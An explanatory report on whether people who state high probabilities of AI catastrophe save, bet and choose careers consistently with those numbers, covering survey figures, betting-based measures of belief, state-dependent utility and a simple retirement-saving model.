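# Do people's career, financial and betting choices match their stated probabilities of AI catastrophe?

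## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe claims, and the challenge to act on it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the chance a person gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term began as AI industry jargon. The New York Times was already writing about it in 2023, and it reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. People who give estimates include Nobel and Turing Award winners, heads of AI companies and safety researchers, and the estimates range from under 0.01% to 99.99%. In this report, a high estimate is about 10% or more, and a low estimate is about 1% or less.

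Someone who gives even odds that everyone will be dead in fifteen years seems to have less use for a pension and more reason to leave an unrelated career and work on the problem. Yet many people with high estimates of AI catastrophe appear to save, invest and work much like everyone else, and critics ask whether they mean what they say. Most of the evidence is anecdote, self-report and a few small public wagers. None of it can show a mismatch (a difference between what a person does and what would make sense given their stated probability, aims and circumstances) until it is clear what the stated probability means.

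### The event, the condition and the date

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Researchers often call a lasting loss of control "permanent disempowerment", meaning that people survive but never again have a say in how the world runs.

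Three well-known estimates near 20% describe the outcome differently. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Both quotations appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has put the chance of human extinction at 10–20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

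These three estimates imply different financial choices, though they look like agreement in a list. Extinction would leave nobody to spend savings, so if Hinton's estimate justifies any financial change, it is spending sooner or giving money to people who might prevent the disaster. Amodei's wording includes disasters with survivors, who would need food, somewhere safe to live and assets that keep their value when banks fail. Someone who expected permanent disempowerment might want to own as many shares as possible beforehand rather than spend sooner, because an economy run by AI systems could grow very fast while paying almost nothing for human work.

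Some estimates also assume that companies will build a particular kind of AI. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes him as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. To turn a conditional figure like that into a forecast for the next ten years, one has to multiply it by the chance that human-level AI arrives in time for the catastrophe to follow within that period. For example, if someone puts that chance at 40%, Christiano's 50% becomes a ten-year risk of 20%, and a conditional estimate of 20% becomes 8%.

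It is often hard to tell whether a stated probability is conditional. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). That sentence contains no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported the figure as the chance "without proper safeguards". If Maxwell is right, Hubinger's overall estimate, which allows for good safeguards helping, is lower than the one he posted and may or may not still be above 10%. Someone arguing for a safety law can reasonably quote the conditional figure, but someone planning their own life needs the overall one.

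Time frames vary just as much. A forum discussion of older estimates, *existential risk from ai survey results*, warns that most of them are not directly comparable: Joseph Carlsmith's covered only the years before 2070 and one type of scenario, while Toby Ord's covered the next hundred years. Other speakers give a time frame but no probability, which leaves no number to compare with their pension choices. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September debate, wrote in a post reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The same week, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

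### How high the stated numbers run

The most useful evidence on researchers who are not public figures is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2024 and published in September 2026. It covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more.

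If over half answered 10% or more, the median answer was at least 10%, which would be a marked rise. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered a question with the same wording, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The size of the rise should be treated with caution, though, because phrasing affects these answers considerably. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that in 2023 the share giving at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. The lowest share came from a question that assumed AI could outperform humans at every task, even though that assumption should push answers up.

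The survey also gives little information about timing. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that one version of the question added "within the next 100 years" and the others had no date. The hundred-year version produced a mean of 14.4%, also cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which is only slightly below the 16.2% for an undated version. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger within a century, or they may have barely considered the deadline. Either way, a researcher's answer about the next hundred years gives almost no guidance on whether that researcher should pay into a pension this year.

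About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing tilts answers towards alarm; AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published before the 2024 results, maintains that such critics underrate the method. Other groups gave quite different estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a mean of 50.5%, but they had chosen to attend, and their question included the extra word "unimpeded". Shendruk notes that in a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants, the highest group median for extinction by 2100 was 4.75%, from specialists in existential risk, while individual answers ranged from zero to about 75%. In November, Sandle (2026) described a newer survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving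 systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy preference that a researcher with a p(doom) of 2% could easily share.

Public figures are a worse sample, because journalists quote the people with striking numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, for instance, reports that Neel Nanda of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called it "ridiculously high". The table lists some of the numbers in circulation in autumn 2026, several of which were stated years earlier, with any event and date the cited account gives.

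| Speaker | Number | Event | Date or condition | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none | Scribner |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | about 80% | AI kills everyone | none | Alexander |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | "doom", undefined | shortly after human-level AI | Alexander |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
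| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | extinction | none | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | none | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yann LeCun, head of the company AMI Labs | under 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Only Hubinger's row has a number, an event and a calendar date. Some speakers may have been more exact in the original interview, with the detail lost as their figures were copied from list to list. One such list gives only "46%" for Christiano.

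### The professor at the festival

The psychologist Paul Bloom recounts hearing a computer science professor on a festival panel give a 99% chance that AIs would make humanity extinct in about ten years. The professor was very funny about it. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement, and the professor dodged the question. Bloom granted that it was none of his business, but suspected the professor dodged partly because his views had no effect on how he lived and he didn't want to admit it.

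The story is almost worthless as evidence about the professor's finances. Bloom never learned whether he saved, and people decline to discuss their pensions with near-strangers for many reasons. The story has lasted because it raises a question that others have asked with money at stake. The economist Bryan Caplan has made a bet on the end of the world, and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen has challenged believers to buy contracts that pay out when share prices fall. Occasionally someone answers directly, as when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told The Atlantic that he does not save for retirement, which Futurism's *AI Death Cult* recounts.

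Listeners tend to draw several conclusions from Bloom's story at once, and each needs different evidence. One is about whether the professor's choices fit a 99% estimate. To judge that, Bloom would have needed to know what the choices were, what the professor wanted, what he owed and how much of his saving his employer arranged for him. Another is about whether he is sincere, which depends on his credence, meaning how strongly he in fact believes in the catastrophe on a scale from 0 to 1. He might hold a credence of 0.99 and never have got round to the paperwork, or hold one of 0.3 and have exaggerated to a festival audience. A third is about whether 99% is the right number. His finances are no evidence on that, because what he does about the college fund doesn't affect whether AI systems will kill everyone.

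The same confusion can also work in a speaker's favour. Bengio redirected his career towards safety, which, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, makes him harder to accuse of performative caution. The career change does support his sincerity, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be correct.

Shendruk argues that no one has measured or calculated the probability of AI catastrophe, and she calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton largely agrees; he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. This is a serious objection to the accuracy of any particular figure, including low ones such as LeCun's, because nobody has a record of past extinctions to count. But people can sincerely believe a hunch and make large decisions based on it. Shendruk also questions motives when she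 suggests that somebody benefits from the hype. Alexander responds that researchers outside the big companies are just as worried, though they could all be sincere and still be wrong.

It is harder to judge whether people's choices match their stated probability when that probability is a hunch. Axios reports that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If "ten percent" means roughly "I can't rule this out and it frightens me", the speaker might as easily have said 5% or 20%. A critic who uses the figure to calculate how much the speaker should save for retirement is then relying on precision the speaker never claimed.

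### When, as well as whether

Most private financial decisions depend on when the catastrophe would come more than on whether it eventually comes. Suppose a stated probability p covers T years, with the same risk in each year. The yearly risk h then satisfies (1 − h)^T = 1 − p, so that

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T).

If the risk is the same every year, the professor's 99% over ten years works out at about 37% a year. A thirteen-year-old would then have a one in ten chance of reaching eighteen, and a college fund would be hard to explain. The low end of Hubinger's estimate, 10% over ten years, comes to about 1% a year. The same child would have a 95% chance of reaching eighteen, so saving for college would still make sense. Someone who expects the danger to arrive with one particular generation of AI would instead concentrate the risk around that time.

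Small errors about dates therefore matter. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" but then restates the forecast as doom by 2030. This puts the same 10% into a little over four years, which more than doubles the yearly risk.

People who all say "20%" can differ just as widely in what they mean. For example, a 40-year-old who will start drawing a pension in 2053 might mean any of the following (the figures are assumed).

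| What "20%" means | Chance of catastrophe before 2053 |
|---|---|
| 20% by 2100, with the same risk every year | 8% |
| 20% if human-level AI arrives, with even odds that it arrives before 2053 and any catastrophe following at once | 10% |
| 20% in total, all of it before 2036 | 20% |
| 20% in every decade | 45% |

Somebody with the 45% reading has good reason to reconsider their pension contributions. Somebody with the 8% reading could ignore AI when deciding how much to contribute, so regular monthly payments would be consistent with their stated probability. At the extreme, a 60-year-old who felt certain of extinction in 2090 would have a p(doom) of 100% but no selfish reason to change anything. If they cared about their grandchildren or humanity's long future, though, they would have reason to use their work and giving to try to prevent a catastrophe they would not live to see.

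## Measuring belief by willingness to bet, and why extinction distorts the measure

Bloom asked about the professor's savings because he didn't want to rely on what the professor said he believed. In work published in the 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a more exact version of the same idea, which was to measure a person's credence by the odds at which that person will bet.

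A ticket pays $1 if it rains in Paris on Sunday and nothing if it stays dry. One person would buy it at any price below 30 cents and sell it at any price above. At 30 cents, a buyer gains 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 if it doesn't, so the expected gain equals the expected loss only for someone who gives rain a 30% chance (0.3 × 70 = 0.7 × 30). This break-even price is the person's betting quotient. De Finetti took the quotient to be the credence itself, while others treat it only as a way of measuring credence.

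Baccelli (2015) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that economists prefer to infer people's beliefs from their choices, even though asking would be easier, partly because choices pick out the beliefs on which people are ready to act. The economist Alex Tabarrok made a similar point when he called a bet "a tax on bullshit". A bet is also about as simple as an action can be, since the bettor is only trying to profit from how they think the world will go.

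Economists infer what people want and believe from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. A revealed belief is a credence inferred in this way. But a choice depends on aims and constraints as well as beliefs. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, may not mind getting wet, or may not own an umbrella. A café owner who gives rain a 30% chance might still pay 40 cents for the Paris ticket, because the dollar would arrive on a day when the terrace was empty. The blogger Noah Smith, quoted in the forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, replied to Tabarrok that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor has at stake.

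### What a dollar is worth after the catastrophe

With AI catastrophe, everybody has something else at stake. Suppose the ticket pays $1 in 2036 if the catastrophe has happened by then, and the buyer pays the price q in 2036 too. The buyer's credence in catastrophe is p. An extra dollar is worth m_D to them after a catastrophe and m_N otherwise. (This is the state-dependent value of money.) If the catastrophe happens, the buyer gains 1 − q dollars, each worth m_D. If it doesn't, they lose q dollars, each worth m_N. For a small ticket, the break-even price satisfies

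p(1 − q)·m_D = (1 − p)q·m_N,

which rearranges to

q = p·m_D / (p·m_D + (1 − p)·m_N).

The bet measures credence correctly only when m_D and m_N are equal, because q then equals p. Otherwise, the error can be very large. The table gives the break-even price of the ticket for some assumed values.

| Credence in catastrophe | Dollar worth three times as much afterwards | Worth the same | Worth a tenth as much | Worth nothing |
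|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents | 0 |
| 10% | 25 cents | 10 cents | 1.1 cents | 0 |
| 50% | 75 cents | 50 cents | 9 cents | 0 |
| 90% | 96 cents | 90 cents | 47 cents | 0 |

If money keeps a tenth of its value in a catastrophe, someone who sincerely believes there is a 50% chance of one will pay only 9 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it happens. A critic who read that price as their credence would accuse them of exaggerating more than fivefold. In extinction, money has no value (m_D = 0), so the price is zero for every credence below 1, and nobody could use it to tell someone at 90% from someone who thinks the idea is nonsense.

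Bets can also overstate someone's credence. If "doom" includes a collapse with survivors, as it does under some of the wider definitions, a dollar that still buys food might be worth three times as much after the collapse as before. Someone with a credence of 10% would then pay up to 25 cents for a bet that pays $1 if doom occurs, as if their credence were 25%.

### An old problem in decision theory

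Economists call this the identification problem, and they were debating it long before people began estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a medical example. A neurological illness has left a man paralysed, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money would be equally useful to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may well enjoy money less if he doesn't recover. If a dollar would be worth half as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies an 82% chance, and if it would be worth a tenth as much, only 47%. Watching her make more choices like this wouldn't show which is right, because all three combinations of belief and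 value would lead to the same decisions.

As Tsakas points out, an observer who only wants to predict which policies she will buy can ignore all this, because any of the pairings will predict her purchases. It matters to someone who wants to know what she believes, for instance to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Critics of someone with a high estimate also want to know whether that person believes the number, and correctly predicting that the person won't buy doom tickets doesn't help them find out.

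Ramsey had avoided the difficulty by using events that he called "ethically neutral", ones whose outcome the bettor doesn't care about for its own sake. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty became a standard one, in effect assumed that the difficulty doesn't arise. In letters to the economist Robert Aumann, he agreed that the problem was serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

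Sometimes the bets are inconsistent, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong with the measure. Baccelli imagines a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that he thinks has even odds of curing or killing her. Suppose her death would make him more cautious about money. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives than on her death, but for a prize of $9 he would rather bet on her death. If her death would instead halve the value of every dollar to him, his bets satisfy all of Savage's rules for consistency but still make her death look less likely than he thinks it is. If money would mean nothing to him without her, his bets also satisfy those rules, but an observer would infer from them that he sees no chance of her dying.

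Someone betting on extinction is in much the same position as a husband who would have no use for money. Baccelli concludes that even when a person's bets are perfectly consistent, an observer can safely infer only that the person gives a probability above zero to any event in which they care how much they would be paid. So anyone who buys a bet on doom in the hope of collecting thinks doom is possible, but an observer can infer nothing about belief from a refusal to buy.

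De Finetti dealt with complications about money by keeping the stakes small. This works for ordinary caution, because few people are nervous about losing a dollar. But Kadane and Winkler (1987) found in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that the person's fortune, apart from the bet, must also be independent of the event, and nobody's fortune is independent of human extinction. Their fuller treatment, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012), compares promissory notes, lotteries and scoring rules (payments that depend on a forecast's accuracy). Stakes outside the bet can distort the answers from all three when the value of money isn't proportional to its amount.

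Prizes for accurate forecasting therefore don't avoid the problem. Tsakas finds that under the most popular scoring rule, which penalizes the squared error of a forecast, the wife's best answer is off by the same ratio as her insurance choice. If a contest on extinction pays out in 2036, only survivors can collect, so every contestant does best by forecasting a zero chance of extinction, whatever they believe.

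### What it would take to correct for it

An observer who knew the ratio m_D/m_N could calculate the credence from the price, provided the ratio wasn't zero. But the observer can't infer that ratio from people's ordinary bets, so the remedies all require some other kind of data.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses the preferences people would have if the probabilities were fixed at some hypothetical level. For example, suppose someone says they would pay 9 cents for the ticket if the chance of catastrophe were exactly 50%. That answer implies that money would keep a tenth of its value in a catastrophe. If the same person will actually pay 2.4 cents, their credence is about 20%. A technical weakness is that the method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, and *On the determination of subjective probability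 by choices* (2000) finds that it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though a related set of axioms does. A more awkward problem for critics of high estimates is that they can't observe a hypothetical choice and have to ask the person about it. If they didn't trust the person to state a probability honestly, it is hard to see why they should trust the person's account of what they would pay in an imaginary world.

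Jacques Drèze, an economist who worked on the question from the early 1960s, relied instead on people who can influence the outcome. His method gets its extra data from what they do to make one outcome more likely when different rewards depend on it. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues against what the paper describes as the received view, that the problem can be solved only in such cases. Even if Drèze's method works perfectly, it suits very few of the people with high estimates, since most of them can't noticeably change the chance of an AI catastrophe.

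Tsakas proposes a cleverer method, in which people bet on something else. Suppose the paralysed husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which pill he got, so she can bet honestly on that. Say she gives an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and 40% if he doesn't. These answers are consistent with the known 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 25%. Together, these figures imply a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the chance of recovery she gave him before she heard of the trial.

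Nobody can collect on a bet in futures where everyone has died, so betting gives people no incentive to answer questions about extinction in those futures carefully. Bets that settle only if humanity survives can still reveal a minimum for someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a funder secretly tosses a fair coin and pays for a large safety programme if it lands heads, and a worried person thinks the programme would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 49%. If a bet on the coin settles only among survivors, that person should price a $1 payout on heads at about 50.5 cents. From this price, an observer could conclude only that the person puts the risk of extinction at 1% or more, which is useful but hardly enough to show whether they really believe it is 50%.

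### People who won't bet, and people whose bet would matter

Some philosophers object to the betting account even for events like rain. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that attempts to define credences through bets, or through preferences more generally, all fail. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about what is likely but no preferences, so he has credences but no betting quotients. A more ordinary example is someone whose religion forbids gambling, who won't pay anything for the Paris ticket but will still take an umbrella if they expect rain.

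The monk is a good reason not to define credence as willingness to bet. But critics of high estimates need only the weaker claim that bets are sometimes evidence of belief, and the monk is not a counterexample to that. The person who dislikes gambling is a bigger practical problem for them. Plenty of people would find it ghoulish to profit from a catastrophe, or wouldn't bother for a few dollars, so a refusal to bet is weak evidence of what they believe even where money would keep its value.

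A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that a person's credence in an event can differ from their credence that it would happen if they bet on it. If the head of an AI company staked a fortune on humanity's survival, they would have another reason to be careful, and might sincerely think catastrophe less likely because of the bet. An observer may not be able to detect this from the bets alone, because people who can influence the events they bet on can still satisfy Savage's axioms, as Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*. For most people with high estimates, though, the effect is negligible, since a schoolteacher's $100 bet, for example, won't alter what AI companies do.

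### Choices that still carry information

Money is still useful if it arrives before a catastrophe or in a future without one. Choices involving such payoffs can show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, but this depends on when they have to pay. For example, a ticket might pay $1 in 2036 if humanity survives. If the buyer also pays for it in 2036, someone who is 90% sure of extinction should still offer almost the full dollar, because they will only have to pay if humanity survives, in which case they also win. If they have to pay today, they give up money they could certainly use now for a 10% chance of a dollar, so they should offer about 10 cents, ignoring interest and impatience.

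Saving for old age works like the ticket paid for today, as does long training for a career that starts in the late 2030s. In a prepaid bet, the person who expects catastrophe instead gets money now and repays it with a premium if the world survives. A put option, a contract that pays when a share price falls below a set level, can also pay out before the disaster if the market falls first. All of these choices depend on more than belief. A student with an overdraft who gives extinction a 1% chance might still turn down the survival ticket at 50 cents because they need the money this week.

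## How much people who expect catastrophe should save, and what they say they do

Saving for retirement is like paying today for the survival ticket, so putting a high probability on AI catastrophe is a reason to save less. Bloom's question to the professor was therefore fair. A small model gives an idea of how much less.

### A benchmark for saving

Suppose a worker earns a fixed amount over their career, saves a share s of it and spends the rest. Retirement lasts b times as long as the career, so b = 0.25 means ten years of retirement after forty years of work. With probability p, a catastrophe comes before retirement and makes the savings useless. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling someone's spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they start out rich or poor. On that assumption, the worker should choose s to maximize

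ln(1 − s) + b(1 − p)·ln(s).

Saving slightly more reduces wellbeing during the career at a rate of 1/(1 − s) and adds to expected wellbeing in retirement at a rate of b(1 − p)/s. At the best saving rate these are equal, so

s = b(1 − p) / (1 + b(1 − p)).

The return on investments doesn't appear in the formula. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets the worker save less for the same later spending, and under logarithmic utility the two effects cancel.

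The table gives the share of income to save in some illustrative cases, assuming b = 0.25 and no investment returns.

| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Logarithmic utility | Greater fear of poverty | Logarithmic utility, with a state pension worth 40% of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 18% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

Under logarithmic utility without a state pension, a worker who gives catastrophe a 10% chance saves 18% of their income instead of 20%. At 50%, they spend 89% of their income instead of 80%, or about a ninth more. Even at the professor's 99%, they would spend only about a quarter more than someone who gives catastrophe no chance. People who follow the model exactly will therefore still seem to live much like everyone else, and the difference will show mainly in their savings.

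Someone who fears poverty more should cut their saving less when they expect catastrophe. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who spends twice as much. If it is worth only an eighth as much (a relative risk aversion of 3), the formula becomes s/(1 − s) = b(1 − p)^(1/3). A worker who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% should then still save 17%, because surviving with no money would be so bad.

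A state pension, by contrast, lowers the best saving rate, because survivors would have something to live on anyway. If the pension replaces 40% of wages, the best rate under logarithmic utility falls to zero once the chance of catastrophe reaches 60%. Existing savings lower it too. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% might reasonably save anything from 2% to 17% of their income, depending on how they feel about poverty and what they already have, and a critic rarely knows much about either.

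The date also matters because p is the chance of catastrophe before the worker retires. The 40-year-old's "20%" could mean anything from an 8% to a 45% chance before 2053. The logarithmic formula gives a saving rate of 19% at the low end of that range and 12% at the high end.

### Extinction risk and impatience

The same reasoning applies year by year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares how much a person should discount the future for their own yearly risk of dying, m, and for humanity's yearly risk of extinction, M. Someone who cares only about themselves should multiply next year's wellbeing by (1 − M)(1 − m), because they don't care whether they die alone or with everybody else.

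If the population is constant, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves should multiply the value of future spending by 1 − M, where M is the probability of extinction. Their own risk of death doesn't affect the calculation because their children can spend the money, but extinction would kill the children too. A parent saving for an inheritance therefore has as much reason to respond to a high estimate of M as a single person saving for old age.

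Someone who knew the date of extinction would behave differently from someone who didn't. Growiec and Prettner find that a fixed date gives no reason to prefer spending this year to spending in ten years' time, as long as both come before the end. For example, someone certain that the world will end in 2046 should still save for 2040.

Most high estimates would affect saving too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between people. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though the estimates varied enormously. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade would add about one percentage point to either figure, so someone who fully accounted for it could easily save more than a slightly less patient colleague who sees no danger.

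The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who accept a high risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This is plausible for investments that take decades to pay off, but much less convincing for spending that people expect to reduce the risk itself, because that spending also makes the future more worth saving for. Growiec and Prettner accept this exception, which covers most of what someone worried about AI would want to fund. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on whether worried people are less patient.

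### Futures in which savings matter less, or more

Even without a catastrophe, a private pension would add little if AI made goods so cheap that everybody could live well without working. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, suggests a rule of thumb that covers both catastrophe and abundance. Savers estimate the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will *not* arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved.

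Denkenberger posted the rule as an unpolished draft, but it comes close to the formula if p includes every future in which savings are useless. For someone who would normally save 20% and sees a 50% chance of transformative AI, the rule gives a savings rate of 10% and the formula gives 11%.

This makes low saving poor evidence of a high p(doom). Someone who gives abundance an 80% chance and extinction a 1% chance should save as little as someone who gives extinction an 81% chance.

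The rule leaves out futures in which AI makes savings matter more than they do now. AI systems might take over most paid work while the income goes to people who own shares and land. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the world would be much worse if people who already owned such assets ended up dramatically richer than those who didn't. Douglas was arguing for government policies to prevent this. A saver who doubts that governments will adopt such policies has a reason to buy assets while still earning a wage.

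In the model, this can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of extinction before retirement, a 20% chance of a job-loss future in which savings have to last three times as long, and a 60% chance that life goes on as usual. The average weight on retirement is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the best saving rate is 0.30/1.30, or 23%. Despite their high estimate of extinction risk, this person should save more than someone who has never thought about AI.

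### Employer matching and early withdrawal

Retirement account rules also affect what a worried person should do. Most of the people whose choices have attracted attention live in the United States, where many employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k). Workers usually pay no income tax on the money until they withdraw it, but if they withdraw it before age 59½, they generally owe a 10% penalty on top of the tax. Many employers match part of what a worker pays in.

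An employer's match on retirement savings can be worth taking even for someone who expects to need the money soon. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents for each dollar a worker pays in, and the worker's income tax rate is 24% both now and later. If the worker pays in $100 and withdraws the full $150 early, they keep $99 after tax and the 10% penalty. If they take the $100 as wages, they keep $76. So a worker who expects the world to end in five years would still gain by paying in enough to get the match, provided that the plan lets them withdraw the money and the employer can't reclaim its share. Many plans allow withdrawals only after a worker leaves the job, which makes the match less useful to someone who plans to keep the job until then.

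Without an employer match, the choice between a 401(k) and an ordinary investment account is less clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, calls the early-withdrawal penalty modest and argues that the tax advantages outweigh it within a fairly small number of years. That depends heavily on the saver's tax rates. If the saver's income tax rate is 24% both when contributing and when withdrawing, and investment gains are taxed at 15%, money in a 401(k) has to grow about eightfold before it beats an ordinary account despite the penalty (ignoring tax on dividends). If the saver withdraws the money while out of work and pays only 12% income tax on it, the 401(k) is ahead from the start.

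### Planning for the worlds in which one survives

People who keep saving despite a high estimate can argue that they need a plan in case they live. In November 2026, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. Both early replies argued against stopping. One said that someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs "a plan for the other 20%", because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them.

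This is a good argument against saving nothing, but it doesn't justify saving as much as before. The benchmark already counts savings as useful only if the saver survives. It still implies saving less, because a saver gives up the money in every future and gets it back in only some of them. If the chance of catastrophe before retirement is 80%, the logarithmic formula gives a saving rate of 5%, and greater fear of poverty raises it to 13%. Planning for the other 20% means saving between a quarter and two-thirds of what the worker normally would.

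Mowshowitz recommends saving more than that, to "most (but not all)" of the usual extent. He thinks artificial general intelligence would very likely destroy everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, but he is unsure when it will arrive. He also gives reasons for saving that the benchmark leaves out. Money could give a person influence at a critical moment, whether or not they ever retire. Being unprepared for a normal future is stressful now and makes it harder to admit a mistake. Living as if there were no tomorrow, he thinks, is fun for a few months, perhaps a year, and then feels empty. He thinks most borrowing is a bad idea for similar reasons, because the borrower may well be alive when the debt falls due.

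Mowshowitz doesn't try to test the claim about emptiness, which is an observation about human nature. But the model supports his broader point that people gain little by spending earlier. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, ignoring the risk and continuing to save 20% is as bad as saving the right amount but losing about 3% of their spending during their career. The equivalent loss is about 0.1% for someone at 10% and about 14% for someone at 90%. These figures assume logarithmic utility and no state pension. Someone at 10% who has never changed their pension contributions has therefore made a very small mistake, if any.

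The opposite error, saving nothing and then surviving, can be much more expensive, because the worker has to live on whatever the state provides or keep working. But people who stop saving can start again, which matters if they expect to find out within a few years whether there will be a catastrophe. Suppose a 25-year-old pauses contributions for five years and then saves until 65, with investments growing at 4% a year after inflation. They would retire with about 22% less than if they had never paused. They could make up the gap by contributing 29% more each year from the age of 30, for instance by saving 26% of their income instead of 20%. A young software engineer can probably manage this, but a 58-year-old who stops saving has far less time to catch up.

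### What individuals say they have done

Nate Soares is the best-known person who expects catastrophe and has stopped paying into a retirement account. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he still has the account from his time at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. When an interviewer asked, he agreed that the chance that humanity has less than ten years left is above 50%.

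His choice is consistent with his stated probability. If the risk is 50% over ten years and stays the same each year, a person twenty-five years from retirement has an 18% chance of reaching it. The logarithmic formula then gives a saving rate of about 4%, and an old account or a state pension would be enough to reduce that to zero.

Soares's 401(k) is weaker evidence about his beliefs than the headline suggests, because he left Google in 2014 and people generally can't keep paying into a former employer's 401(k). His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is better evidence, though he is the only source for it. His current estimate also doesn't show what he believed when he stopped saving.

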